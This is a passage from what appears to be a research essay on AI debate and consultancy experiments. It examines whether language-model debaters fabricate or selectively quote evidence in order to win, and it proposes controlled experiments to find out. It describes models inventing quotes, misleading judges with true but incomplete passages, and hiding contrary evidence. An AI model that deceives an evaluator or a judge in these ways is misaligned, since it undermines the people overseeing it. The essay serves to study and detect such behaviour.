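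Neither these prompts nor Rahman and colleagues' account of gathering the sources mentions a person or program comparing the tagged words with the linked page. "Verified" here means only that the debater supplied a citation, but a judge could easily take it to mean more. One human judge praised how the "green highlighted phrases" fitted into the AI's sentences, and Khan and colleagues also used green for quotes that had passed their check.

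String matching would not help much with this format, because a debater can state a key insight accurately in its own words. A reader has to check whether the page supports the statement, which takes two comparisons. Comparing the statement with the expanded snippet the debater received shows whether the debater reported its source accurately, and comparing that snippet with the original page shows whether the expansion introduced errors. If GPT-4o added a false detail while expanding a snippet, a debater that repeated it would misinform the judge while reporting its source correctly. Web pages change, so experimenters need to save both the page and the snippet when they run the debate.

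The five classes still apply, with small changes. Linking to the wrong page is like naming the wrong speaker, and a made-up statistic is like an invented line. Real evidence that doesn't support the claim remains the hardest fault to catch. In one of Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant had to defend the false claim that an early Covid-19 vaccine produced little increase in neutralising antibodies. It cited a trial in which vaccinated people had 1.9 to 4.6 times the antibody levels of people who had recovered from the disease, and called this ratio modest. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the vaccine raised anyone's antibodies. When the judge, another model, asked for a benchmark, the consultant offered a second vaccine's ratio of 3.8 as a stronger response, although 3.8 is within the first vaccine's range. The judge decided that the claim was true.

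### Coding twice and reporting agreement

Whether a quote supports a claim is partly a matter of judgement, so at least two people should classify the same quotes independently. They shouldn't know which debater had the correct answer or who won. Otherwise they may call an error a slip when the honest debater makes it and an invention when the dishonest debater does, which would create the pattern the experiment is supposed to test for. Names and answers in the transcript will sometimes reveal the roles, but the classifiers can at least check each quote against the source before reading the rest of the argument.

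The coders need to see verified quotes too. A sensible plan is to classify every failed or untagged quote and a random sample of the verified ones, then use the sample to estimate how many verified quotes are misleading. Without the sample, misattributed quotes and real quotes that don't support the claim would rarely appear in the results.

The share of quotes on which the coders agree can look impressive even when they disagree about most of the interesting cases. Suppose each coder calls 90 of 100 quotes accurate and 10 faulty, and they agree on 92. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

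κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Together the two coders flagged 14 quotes, but both flagged only six of them.

Experimenters should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements. A third person can then settle the disputed cases. Experimenters should also publish a table of which classes the coders confused. Confusing slips with splices matters little for the question of strategy, but if the coders often disagree about whether a line is a splice or an invention, any count of invented lines is unreliable.

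Published debate experiments have mostly not measured whether coders agree when classifying quotes. Khan and colleagues describe 161 mistakes by their human judges but give no measure of agreement between coders. For a different task, rating how heavily each argument used various persuasion strategies, Rahman and colleagues report correlations of 0.56 to 0.68 between GPT-4o's ratings and Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Correlation is a weak substitute for agreement, because two models' ratings would correlate perfectly even if one model always rated exactly one point higher. GPT-4o had also written the arguments it was rating. If models classify quotes, people should check a sample of the classifications against the source, since two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

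## Does false quoting rise when it helps the debater?

A debater defending the wrong answer has more use for invented evidence than its opponent, so a first test is to compare how often each misquotes. If debaters in the honest role also invent quotes, a weak case can't be the whole explanation. If they almost never do, and debaters in the dishonest role often do, then arguing for the wrong answer leads to false quotes, though those quotes may still be mistakes.

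### What debaters with the correct answer do

The evidence about the honest role is limited. The error analysis by Khan and colleagues reports figures of 3% for consultancy and 0% for debate, but these count only unverified quotes from the honest side that contributed to a judge's mistake, so they don't give a rate of false quoting.

The 3% is a share of all wrongly judged consultancies, but at least 74% of those had a consultant defending the wrong answer, and so no honest-role expert. The 3% must come from the remaining 26%, which makes it about one in nine of the cases where an honest-role quote could have contributed to the mistake, or more if some of the 26% also had dishonest-role consultants. That rate is much higher, but it rests on only about three consultancies, since judges made 161 mistakes and roughly 100 of them were in consultancies.

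Khan and colleagues have no matching category for unverified quotes from the dishonest side. The nearest covers judges who sided with a consultant in the dishonest role "despite no plausible evidence", and it accounts for 14% of the wrongly judged consultancies. Some of those consultants may have invented quotes and others may have offered none, so we can't compare the honest and dishonest roles even on this narrow measure.

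The zero for debates also doesn't show that having an opponent keeps honest-role debaters accurate. Consultants' arguments were about twice as long as debaters', which left more room for mistakes. Consultants also always saw the reminder that winning came before absolute honesty, whereas debaters saw it only in interactive debates.

Human debaters may lie to win even when they are defending the correct answer. Michael and colleagues scored both roles by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to the debater's answer, so moving the judge from 50% to 80% raised a debater's score from −1 to about −0.32, whether or not the answer was true. In 8% of the wrongly judged debates and 4% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the person defending the correct answer said something false and somebody exposed it. The judges made few mistakes, so these percentages represent about two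 debates and one consultancy.

In at least one debate, a human debater in the honest role lied on purpose, thinking it was the best way to win, and the judge chose the wrong answer. In another, the honest-role debater had misread the story. The platform highlighted genuine quotes for the judge, so these debaters were probably misstating the source in their own words rather than faking quotations. But a model in the honest role has the same motive to win, so we can't assume that all its false quotes are accidents.

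### Counting false quotes by role

Published counts of quotes mostly don't measure whether false quoting rises when it helps the debater. Khan and colleagues count verified and unverified quotes for each model. Michael and colleagues measure how much text debaters quote in each setting, including debates between copies of GPT-4. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) train Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to win debates and measure how its use of quotes changes during training. None of these counts separates the honest role from the dishonest one.

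Someone could do the count with existing transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues trained their model partly on 335 of Khan and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which contain 1,005 speeches from each role. The stories and correct answers are in the QuALITY dataset, so a program could find each role's quotes that don't match the story, and people could then classify them. The main drawback is that these debaters kept only the most persuasive of 32 drafts, so the count would miss any quotes in the discarded drafts. Michael and colleagues' 87 GPT-4 debates would make a smaller sample. They released a dataset with the code for their debate platform.

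The count should include false statements about the opponent's quotes. In a transcript from Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters disagree about whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The debater arguing for marriage quotes a proposal the man has rehearsed, in which he says he needs a wife "for at least a year or two". Its opponent replies that this quote isn't in the text, then gives the same line, word for word, as the actual one.

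One trained debater that falsely accused its opponent of inventing evidence seems to have been confused, though the accusation alone would probably make us suspect strategy. The accusation had little chance of working, because the judge could see that the program had accepted the quote from both debaters. The accuser had also complained about its opponent's quotes in its opening speech, which it wrote before seeing anything its opponent had said.

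### A worked comparison

Suppose someone checks 1,000 quotes from each role and finds that 40 are false in the honest role and 100 in the dishonest role. These numbers are invented to illustrate what such a result could establish.

The rates are 4% and 10%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. If every quote were independent of the others, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0113

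or 1.13 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 3.8 to 8.2 points.

Quotes from the same debate aren't independent, though. A debater that has misunderstood one scene may misquote it several times. If each debater supplies m quotes per debate and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten quotes and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 1,000 quotes in each role then carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The interval widens to between 2.9 and 9.1 points, but the gap is still clearly above zero.

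Debates about the same story may also resemble each other. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story in the sets they used with model judges, so an analyst should treat stories, rather than debates, as independent. This can widen the confidence interval, but comparing the two debaters within each debate usually narrows it, because a story that is hard to quote accurately will raise both debaters' error rates.

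### Why the gap isn't the strategic share

We can't safely assume that both roles make errors at the same rate, or that honest-role debaters never invent quotes to win. If both were true, the honest role's 4% would be the ordinary error rate, and the extra 6 points in the dishonest role would be strategic, making up 60% of that role's false quotes.

Write e for the rate of false quotes that come from error and s for the rate of those that the debater wouldn't have produced without something to win. With h for the honest role and d for the dishonest role,

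gap = (e_d − e_h) + (s_d − s_h)

The gap equals s_d only if e_d = e_h and s_h = 0. Every row of the table has the same totals, 40 and 100 false quotes per 1,000, but the strategic share in the dishonest role ranges from none to nearly all.

| What is happening | Honest role | Dishonest role | Strategic share in the dishonest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error, and only the dishonest role invents to win | 40 errors, 0 strategic | 40 errors, 60 strategic | 60% |
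| More error in the dishonest role, and no strategy | 40 errors, 0 strategic | 100 errors, 0 strategic | 0% |
| Little error, and both roles invent to win | 10 errors, 30 strategic | 10 errors, 90 strategic | 90% |
| Some of everything | 25 errors, 15 strategic | 60 errors, 40 strategic | 40% |

The row with no strategy is quite plausible, because the wrong answer usually has less text to support it. Suppose a model misquotes 2% of the time when the story contains a passage that supports its point and 20% of the time when it doesn't, with no regard to winning. Suppose also that supporting text is missing for one in nine of the honest-role debater's quotes and four in nine of the dishonest-role debater's. This single error-prone process then produces the whole gap between the honest-role rate, 8/9 × 2% + 1/9 × 20% = 4%, and the dishonest-role rate, 5/9 × 2% + 4/9 × 20% = 10%.

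Khan and colleagues found some evidence that the text favours the correct answer. Compared with debates that allowed both quotes and arguments, model judges were much more accurate when debaters could present only quotes, and less accurate when they could present only arguments. Real quotes therefore seem to help the honest role more than the dishonest one.

But the shortage doesn't affect every question. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because a long story offers many quotes that make the best wrong answer look true. Sometimes it is the correct answer that lacks quotable support. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. (Mistaken judgments are probably unusual in this respect, so these aren't estimates for debates in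 general.)

Concessions can hide part of a gap in false quoting between the honest and dishonest roles. Khan and colleagues found that debaters sometimes conceded even when the prompt told them not to, and did so much more often when defending the wrong answer. A debater that concedes has no need to invent evidence. If concessions are most common where real evidence is scarcest, a low rate of false quotes in the dishonest role could partly reflect debaters conceding on the questions where they would have been most likely to invent quotes. An analyst should report concessions separately and repeat the comparison without them.

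Khan and colleagues used a critic in some runs, which creates a similar problem. They told it that if the story had no supporting quotes, it should help the debater build an argument that didn't rely on them. Debaters in the dishonest role would have received this advice more often. A small gap in false quoting between the two roles in those runs might therefore mean only that the critic had steered debaters away from quoting.

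### Why both debaters need the same prompt

Different instructions could also create a gap. If an experimenter gave the dishonest-role debater tips on deception, extra false quotes from that side could mean that the model was following its instructions. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both debaters identical prompts.

Khan and colleagues had two reasons for this choice besides avoiding concessions. Different prompts might produce small differences in style that reveal to the judge which debater is defending the correct answer. And in real use nobody would know which answer was correct, so nobody would know which debater to give the deceptive prompt.

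They also ran debates between copies of one model, so neither side was better at copying text. Apart from chance, differences in false quoting between the roles in those debates should come from the assigned answer and the evidence available for it. This comparison doesn't test incentives, because both debaters have the same goal and gain the same amount by winning. Changing the role mainly changes how much real evidence a debater has, so a test of incentives would have to vary the payoff separately.

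### Matching questions by available evidence

An experimenter can first find out how much of the gap comes from scarce evidence. People who have read the story, but not the debate, could list the passages that support each answer and rate how strongly each passage supports it. The experimenter would then compare honest-role and dishonest-role debaters whose answers had similar support. The experimenter could also measure an answer's support by showing a judge only real quotes chosen for that answer and recording how confident the judge becomes in it.

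The ratings need to come from people who haven't seen the debaters' quotes. Otherwise, a persuasive made-up quote might lead them to overrate the support for an answer, or badly chosen quotes might lead them to underrate it. Khan and colleagues found that judges in debate most often erred because the honest-role debater chose quotes badly, so a debater's quotes are a poor guide to the evidence it could have used.

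In the worked example, matching would remove the gap, because both roles have a false-quote rate of 2% where the story supports their point and 20% where it doesn't. But showing this would take more data than detecting the original gap. The honest role has only about 111 quotes on points the story doesn't support, compared with 444 for the dishonest role. Even if both observed rates were exactly 20%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 8 percentage points either side of zero, treating quotes from the same debate as independent.

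Questions where the correct answer is harder to support are especially useful for testing whether scarcity causes false quotes. If it does, honest-role debaters should misquote more than their opponents on these questions. If dishonest-role debaters still misquoted more, scarcity would be a poor explanation.

Matching the two sides on available evidence can't by itself separate error from strategy. A debater that deliberately invents quotes whenever it runs out of real ones should do so equally often on both sides once they have equally little evidence, just as an error-prone debater would. So if matching closes the gap in false quoting between the sides, we learn that false quoting depends on the available evidence, but not whether the debater is inventing quotes to win.

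### Quoting when there is nothing to win

To find out how much the contest adds to false quoting, an experimenter can give the same model the same story and answer without an opponent, judge or score. The model would be asked for the passages that best support that answer. It would use the same quote format as in the debate and have the same permission to say that no suitable passage exists.

Consultancy can't serve as this condition, because the consultant still has to persuade the judge.

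Suppose the debates again produce 40 false quotes per 1,000 in the honest role and 100 in the dishonest role. If the model produces 38 and 95 when it is only collecting passages, the contest adds almost nothing, and the gap between the roles exists without it. If it produces 30 and 40, the contest adds 10 in the honest role and 60 in the dishonest role. That would be much better evidence that debaters invent quotes to win. It would also show that the contest led to some of the false quotes in the honest role, which a simple comparison of roles would have counted as ordinary error.

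But a debate also differs from a list of passages in ways that could make copying harder. The debater has to fit its quotes into an argument of about 100 words and, after the opening round, deal with its opponent's text. For a fairer comparison, the experimenter could have the model write the same kind of argument for a reader who wants to understand the best case for each answer, with nobody choosing a winner. Using only opening arguments would keep an opponent's text out of both versions.

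If a model invents just as many quotes when it has no debate to win, the cause may be copying errors, but it may also be earlier training that taught the model to supply a quote whenever someone asks for one.

### Telling debaters about the check

If a debater invents quotes because they help it win, it should invent fewer when it expects the judge to find out. In their prompt, Khan and colleagues told every debater about the fact checker, listed verified quotes as crucial under the judging criteria, and warned of "deductions for unverified quotes". False quotes still appeared, but they are somewhat less likely to be strategic, since a debater that understood the rules had a reason to avoid them. Because every debater received the warning, we can't tell how many false quotes it prevented.

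Arnesen and colleagues didn't mention a check in their debaters' prompt, although they told the judge in its prompt that a program marks quotes that aren't in the text. Comparing their debaters with Khan and colleagues', which were told about a check, wouldn't show whether the warning reduces false quoting. Arnesen and colleagues' Llama-3-8B is much weaker than Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo, so it might misquote more for that reason alone. It was also trained on arguments that GPT-4-Turbo wrote after being told about the check, so it could have learned to quote carefully from those examples without being warned.

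A proper test would use one model and randomly assign what debaters are told about quote checking. Some would read that a program checks every quote and shows the judge the result, and others that the judge can't tell real quotes from invented ones. Both statements should be true, so the experimenter would hide the results from the judge in the second group's debates and count the false quotes afterwards. As in the test without a contest, opening arguments give the cleanest comparison, because in Khan and colleagues' format debaters see in later rounds which quotes passed and could learn about the check without being told.

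A third group of debaters should be asked to copy quotes carefully, with no mention of checking. Suppose the false-quote rate in the dishonest role is 10% when the judge can't tell which quotes are false, 7% after a request for care and 3% after a warning that quotes will be checked. Extra care could explain the drop from 10% to 7%. It is harder to explain the further drop to 3% that way, although the warning might just prompt more care than the request does.

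The warning also has to describe a judge that acts on the marks, and model judges don't always do so. In debates on 150 questions, Khan and colleagues changed verified quotes to unverified ones for one side at a time. With their early prompts, this hardly changed the judge's accuracy, because the judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were changed and low when the correct side's were. An invented quote would therefore have helped a debater as much as a real one under the early prompts, but very little under the stricter one.

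Khan and colleagues made these changes to finished transcripts, so their debaters had no chance to adapt. An experimenter could instead tell debaters in advance which kind of judge they would face. The story, the assigned answer and the checking program would stay the same, and only the value of a false quote would change. If debaters misquoted more when facing the gullible judge, their false quoting would be incentive-sensitive.

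A program that checks only tagged quotes could help to rule out carelessness. An experimenter could tell one group of debaters that the program ignores untagged quotes and that the judge trusts any quote the program doesn't reject. The experimenter would tell a comparison group only that tagged quotes need extra care. If false quotes moved from tagged passages into ordinary quotation marks only in the first group, those debaters would be responding to the chance of detection, though they could do so without representing any particular quote as false.

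## How false quoting changes with model capability

If false quotes are copying errors, better models should produce fewer of them. Khan and colleagues found this pattern when they compared debaters built on different models, including OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotes, with a notably lower share of unverified quotes than the other models. It also produced fewer quotes classed as fake under the stricter test. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more. The results appear only in charts, without rates in the text, so they are better evidence that the models differ in this direction than of how much they differ.

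The Claude models used the most quotes, but short ones, while stronger debaters used more long verified quotes. Longer quotes are more likely to fail the check because each extra word is another chance for an error. If a model copies each word correctly 99.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a ten-word quote will pass about 95% of the time and a 40-word quote about 82% of the time. A low share of unverified quotes is therefore more impressive in a debater that uses long quotes. The test for fakes also excludes quotes of seven words or fewer, which should have helped the Claude models. They still had more fakes than GPT-4-Turbo, though they also used more quotes.

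### Strong debaters and capable models

"Stronger" here means more persuasive. Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by Elo rating, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141 when keeping the best of 16 drafts, Claude 2.1 scored 79 with the best of four, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −60 with the best of 16. At these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 about 59% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 76%.

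The ratings came from model judges that were told to trust only verified quotes. Accurate quoting would therefore raise a debater's rating even if the debater were no better at anything else, and Khan and colleagues think it partly explains GPT-4-Turbo's success. So the link between strength and accurate quoting was partly a result of how the debates were judged. Human judges didn't reproduce the ranking exactly. Their results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were very similar, although the two models' ratings differed by 139 points.

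If more capable models do produce fewer false quotes, the trend would fit both confabulation and strategic fabrication, since both predict that GPT-4-Turbo would have the fewest in these debates. Under confabulation, a better model copies more accurately and is more likely to find a real passage that supports its point. A strategic debater would also improve, because a capable model is more likely to connect the prompt's warning about unverified quotes with its chances of winning, and so to avoid inventing a line that the program would catch. A weaker model might invent the line anyway because it hadn't taken in the rule.

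The models differed in more than scale, because two companies trained them on different data and with different post-training. Khan and colleagues found that some prompt changes that helped Claude models didn't help GPT models, so one shared prompt may have suited some debaters better than others. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument. Some debaters also had trouble using the quote tags, which would make a model look less accurate even if it had copied every word accurately.

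### How accurately current models quote

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and current models copy text much more accurately, at least when they are given the passage they need. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes using sections from clinical guidelines. The prompt required them to support every claim with a short word-for-word quote. A program then checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, and a second model judged whether the matching quotes supported the claim.

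| Model | Quotes that match the cited section | Claims with a matching quote | Claims that matching quotes fully support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 96.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |

All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotes passed the program's check. The program was somewhat more lenient than Khan and colleagues' check because it accepted quotes with a marked gap in the middle. But it was also stricter because it rejected real sentences if the model cited the wrong section, so not all of Haiku 4.5's failures are invented quotes.

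Small models quoted least accurately, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5-mini, at 99.1% accuracy, did better than the newer and larger GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 66.2%, but it was also the only model tested that doesn't reason before answering.

These results make copying errors a less convincing explanation for false quotes from the best models. If Opus 5 debated a story and 5% of its quotes were false, we would want to know why it copied guidelines so much more accurately. One innocent explanation is that the guidelines always contained the information the question asked for. Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to a best case and expect worse results when the evidence is missing. A debater in the dishonest role often lacks evidence for its answer.

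The length of the source could also matter, though perhaps less than it seems. The models read about four guideline sections per question, and the only section whose length Zhang and colleagues give has 5,405 characters. If that is typical, the models read about as much text as a debater reads in a QuALITY story. Long passages are harder to copy than short ones. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on reproducing data over thousands of tokens and concluded that even the best remain unreliable. It notes that training minimises the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that any particular long output is perfect. Debaters rarely quote more than a few sentences, so this problem should affect them much less.

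### Invented citations

Models are far less accurate when they have to cite a source from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of four indexes. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

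Opus 4.8 did best partly by declining to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. A debater that declines to give evidence may lose, so a model's low fabrication rate in ordinary use might not carry over to debate.

Where a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references, meaning real papers with a working identifier. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Topaz and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Even the verifiable references often had errors, and many listed the right first author with made-up co-authors. A debater might similarly start a quote correctly and make up the rest.

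Giving a model access to sources helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results still made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation points to a page that doesn't support it. In about two-thirds of the cases they missed, the models claimed that the page "expressly states" the point or something similar. Some of the hard cases that GPT-5 missed included a word-for-word quote, and in 92% of these the quote wasn't on the cited page. (These are shares of the mistakes, not of all the citations tested.)

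None of these measurements comes from a debate. They show that current models still invent and misreport sources when they have no opponent to beat, and that the rate depends heavily on the task. We can't work out the rate for current debaters from these tests, and it could be close to Opus 5's with the guidelines or a good deal higher.

### Real quotes that mislead

A debater that quotes perfectly can still mislead the judge by choosing which passages to quote. Khan and colleagues found that consultants in the dishonest role often left out passages that would have disproved their answer, as in the consultancy about Haron Gorka.

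A judge can learn very little from a consultant's failure to produce contrary evidence, because a consultant with the correct answer may have none to produce. Suppose that consultants produce none 90% of the time when defending the correct answer and 80% of the time when defending the wrong one (both numbers are invented). A judge who starts at 50% should raise the probability that the consultant is right only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

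Khan and colleagues call this quoting strategic, and it worked like a strategy. But we can't infer that the consultant noticed the contrary passages and decided to hide them, because a model looking for text that matches its assigned answer would leave out most of the same passages.

This analysis also can't show whether models switch from invented quotes to selective ones as they improve, because all of its consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts per argument. Khan and colleagues showed human judges some consultancies by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and found those models less persuasive, but they didn't analyse how the weaker consultants chose their quotes.

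Models also quote incompletely when they aren't trying to win a debate. In the guideline test, Opus 5 attached a real quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For example, it claimed that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quote mentioned only the aspirin, not the 12 weeks. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections for the missing support, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Opus 5 had mostly read the evidence but hadn't quoted enough of it, so we shouldn't immediately treat similar gaps in a debater's quotes as deception.

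Experiments on persuasion give mixed evidence about a shift from lying to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories under an instruction to stick to the truth. It still increased belief by 4.55 points on average, about a third of the effect in the earlier studies without that constraint. The model seemed to be paltering. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. This shows that a model can increase belief in conspiracy theories without lying, but it may also have paltered in the earlier studies, in addition to lying.

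*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined whether persuaders would avoid outright falsehoods and rely on misleading truths instead. The models made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%. The true gap may be smaller, because misleading statements are harder to spot. In both studies a model talked to a person with no opposing debater, so neither shows what a capable debater does when it faces an opponent and a quote checker.

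Studying a shift between false quotes and misleading real ones in debates would require counting both. Shi and colleagues already separate fabricated sources from accurate quotes that a model uses out of context. An experimenter would also need to know what the debater could have quoted. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how a goal distorts a model's account of true facts, gives each scenario a set of evidence statements that the researchers reviewed. A similar list of the important passages in each story would show which ones a debater left out.

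### Varying size and checking together

An experimenter could separate better copying from a better response to the rules by repeating the earlier test, in which only some debaters expect a quote check, on small and large models from one family. Using one family removes many differences between companies, though not every difference in training. Each debater should write one draft, because choosing among several could change the number of false quotes.

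Debate researchers already have most of the methods needed for this experiment. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same verified and unverified marks in its debates. Arnesen and colleagues describe 2024 debate research that varied model size to get debaters of different skill. The new step would be to test each model size with and without the quote check.

The table gives invented false-quote rates for the dishonest role under three explanations.

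| Explanation | Small model, no check | Small model, check | Large model, no check | Large model, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors that the warning doesn't affect | 12% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Copying errors that the warning halves by prompting more care | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Copying errors in the small model, and inventions in the large one when it doesn't expect a check | 12% | 11% | 10% | 2% |

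With the check on, the large model is more accurate in every row. Khan and colleagues' comparison took place under this condition, which is why it can't distinguish between the explanations. The useful number is how much more the check reduces false quoting in the large model than in the small one:

(large, no check − large, check) − (small, no check − small, check)

This difference is zero in the top row and −4.5 points where the warning prompts more care, because the small model has more careless errors to remove. Where the large model invents quotes, the difference is (10 − 2) − (12 − 11), or 7 points. With 1,000 independent quotes in each of the four conditions, its 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side. If quotes from the same debate were as closely related as in the earlier worked comparison, the interval would extend about 4.8 points on either side and still be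 clearly above zero.

A larger model might also follow any instruction better, including one to be careful. Tests at each model size therefore also need the two earlier controls, one that asks the model to copy carefully and one with nothing to win.

The experimenter should also classify the verified quotes. Suppose the check reduces the large model's false quotes from 100 to 20 per 1,000, but the quotes that the model trims misleadingly or attributes to the wrong speaker rise from 30 to 90. The debater would seem much more accurate to the judge, but the total number of faulty quotes would have fallen only from 130 to 110.

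## How optimising debaters to win changes false quoting

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 differ in so many ways that experimenters can learn little about how the pressure to win affects a debater by comparing the two models' quotes. They can study that pressure more directly by making one model more persuasive, either by choosing among its drafts or by training it on the judge's reactions. Both methods can change how often a judge sees false quotes, even if the model never plans to deceive.

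### Choosing the most persuasive draft

In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N drafts of an argument, a scoring model rates how persuasive each one is, and only the highest-rated draft goes into the debate. Suppose a debater writes four independent drafts, each with a 30% chance of containing a fake quote.

The model puts a fake quote in 30% of its drafts, and the scorer picks one draft out of four. If the scorer rejects drafts with fake quotes whenever it can, the chosen draft contains one only when all four do, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If the scorer always prefers a draft with a fake quote, the chosen draft contains one whenever at least one of the four does, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The model and its weights are the same in both cases.

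| Number of drafts | Scorer rejects fakes when it can | Scorer is indifferent to fakes | Scorer always prefers fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 30% | 76% |
| 16 | Almost 0% | 30% | 99.7% |

Real scorers are less consistent than this. With two drafts, there is a 9% chance that both contain a fake and a 42% chance that exactly one does. If the scorer picks the fake in 60% of those one-fake pairs, fakes appear in 9% + 0.6 × 42%, or about 34%, of the chosen arguments. The scorer can favour fakes without detecting them, because it may give higher scores to quotes that state the answer outright, which invented quotes often do.

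Selection can also make finished debates a poor guide to how differently the model behaves in the two roles. Suppose fake quotes appear in 10% of honest-role drafts and 30% of dishonest-role drafts, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a scorer picks from four drafts and always chooses one with a fake quote when it can, the rates in the debates are 34% and 76%, a gap of 42 points. If it always avoids fake quotes when it can, both rates are below 1% and the gap almost disappears.

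When fake quotes help a debater win, a scorer that chooses among the model's drafts will select more drafts that contain them. The model and scorer together then respond to the incentive, even if the model alone does not. To test whether the model also responds, experimenters should keep the rejected drafts. If fake quotes appear in 30% of all drafts and 76% of chosen ones, selection explains the increase. If the rate among all drafts also rises when the debater learns that the judge can't check quotes, the model itself is responding.

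### A scorer that can see failed quotes

Khan and colleagues ran the quote check on every draft before scoring it. The scorer had no access to the story, but its input marked which quotes had failed. The input also included a stock reply from the opponent, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The score was the log probability the scorer assigned to the debater's answer. Because no real opponent could expose a false quote at this stage, only the check's marks could lower a draft's score for including one.

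Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring draft, so a small difference in score can be decisive. In one example, two drafts argue that a story's narrator doesn't admire a man who pretends to be an alien to get a job. Their scores correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both easily beat the stock reply, but only the first is kept. A single unverified quote could plausibly lower a draft's score by that much.

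For every base model, the debaters that Khan and colleagues optimised used more verified quotes on average than the ordinary versions, both with best-of-N and in the runs with a critic. We would expect this when the scorer's input shows which quotes are real. However, these figures are counts of verified quotes, so the share of quotes that are false may not have fallen.

This result also doesn't show that the marks caused the improvement. The scorer may have favoured real quotes because they were more detailed or fitted the argument better. An experimenter could easily test this by scoring the same drafts with and without the marks and comparing how many false quotes the winners contain. Since the drafts would be identical, any consistent difference would come from the marks.

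The number of drafts should be the only other thing that changes. Khan and colleagues mostly sampled at a temperature of 0.8 but used 1.0 when the debater wrote 32 drafts. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token.) A higher temperature makes the drafts more varied but probably also makes copying slips more common, which could hide some of the benefit of choosing from more drafts. In their tests, GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive after 16 drafts, and they suspect the higher temperature was part of the reason.

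Best-of-N selection may raise or lower the number of false quotes more when the debater is defending the wrong answer, because there is more variation to choose from. Khan and colleagues found that the scores of 16 drafts varied much more in that role than when the debater was defending the right answer. They suggest that there are many poor ways to argue for a wrong answer and that best-of-N discards the unpersuasive ones.

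Optimising models to be more persuasive made judges more accurate in debate, where models gained more when defending the correct answer, but less accurate in consultancy, where they gained more when defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that optimisation gave consultants a chance to "explore deceptive approaches". The program checked the consultants' quotes too, so quote checking alone didn't make optimisation safe. This result also doesn't show that optimised consultants invented more, since they could mislead judges by leaving out inconvenient passages.

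### Training debaters with reinforcement learning

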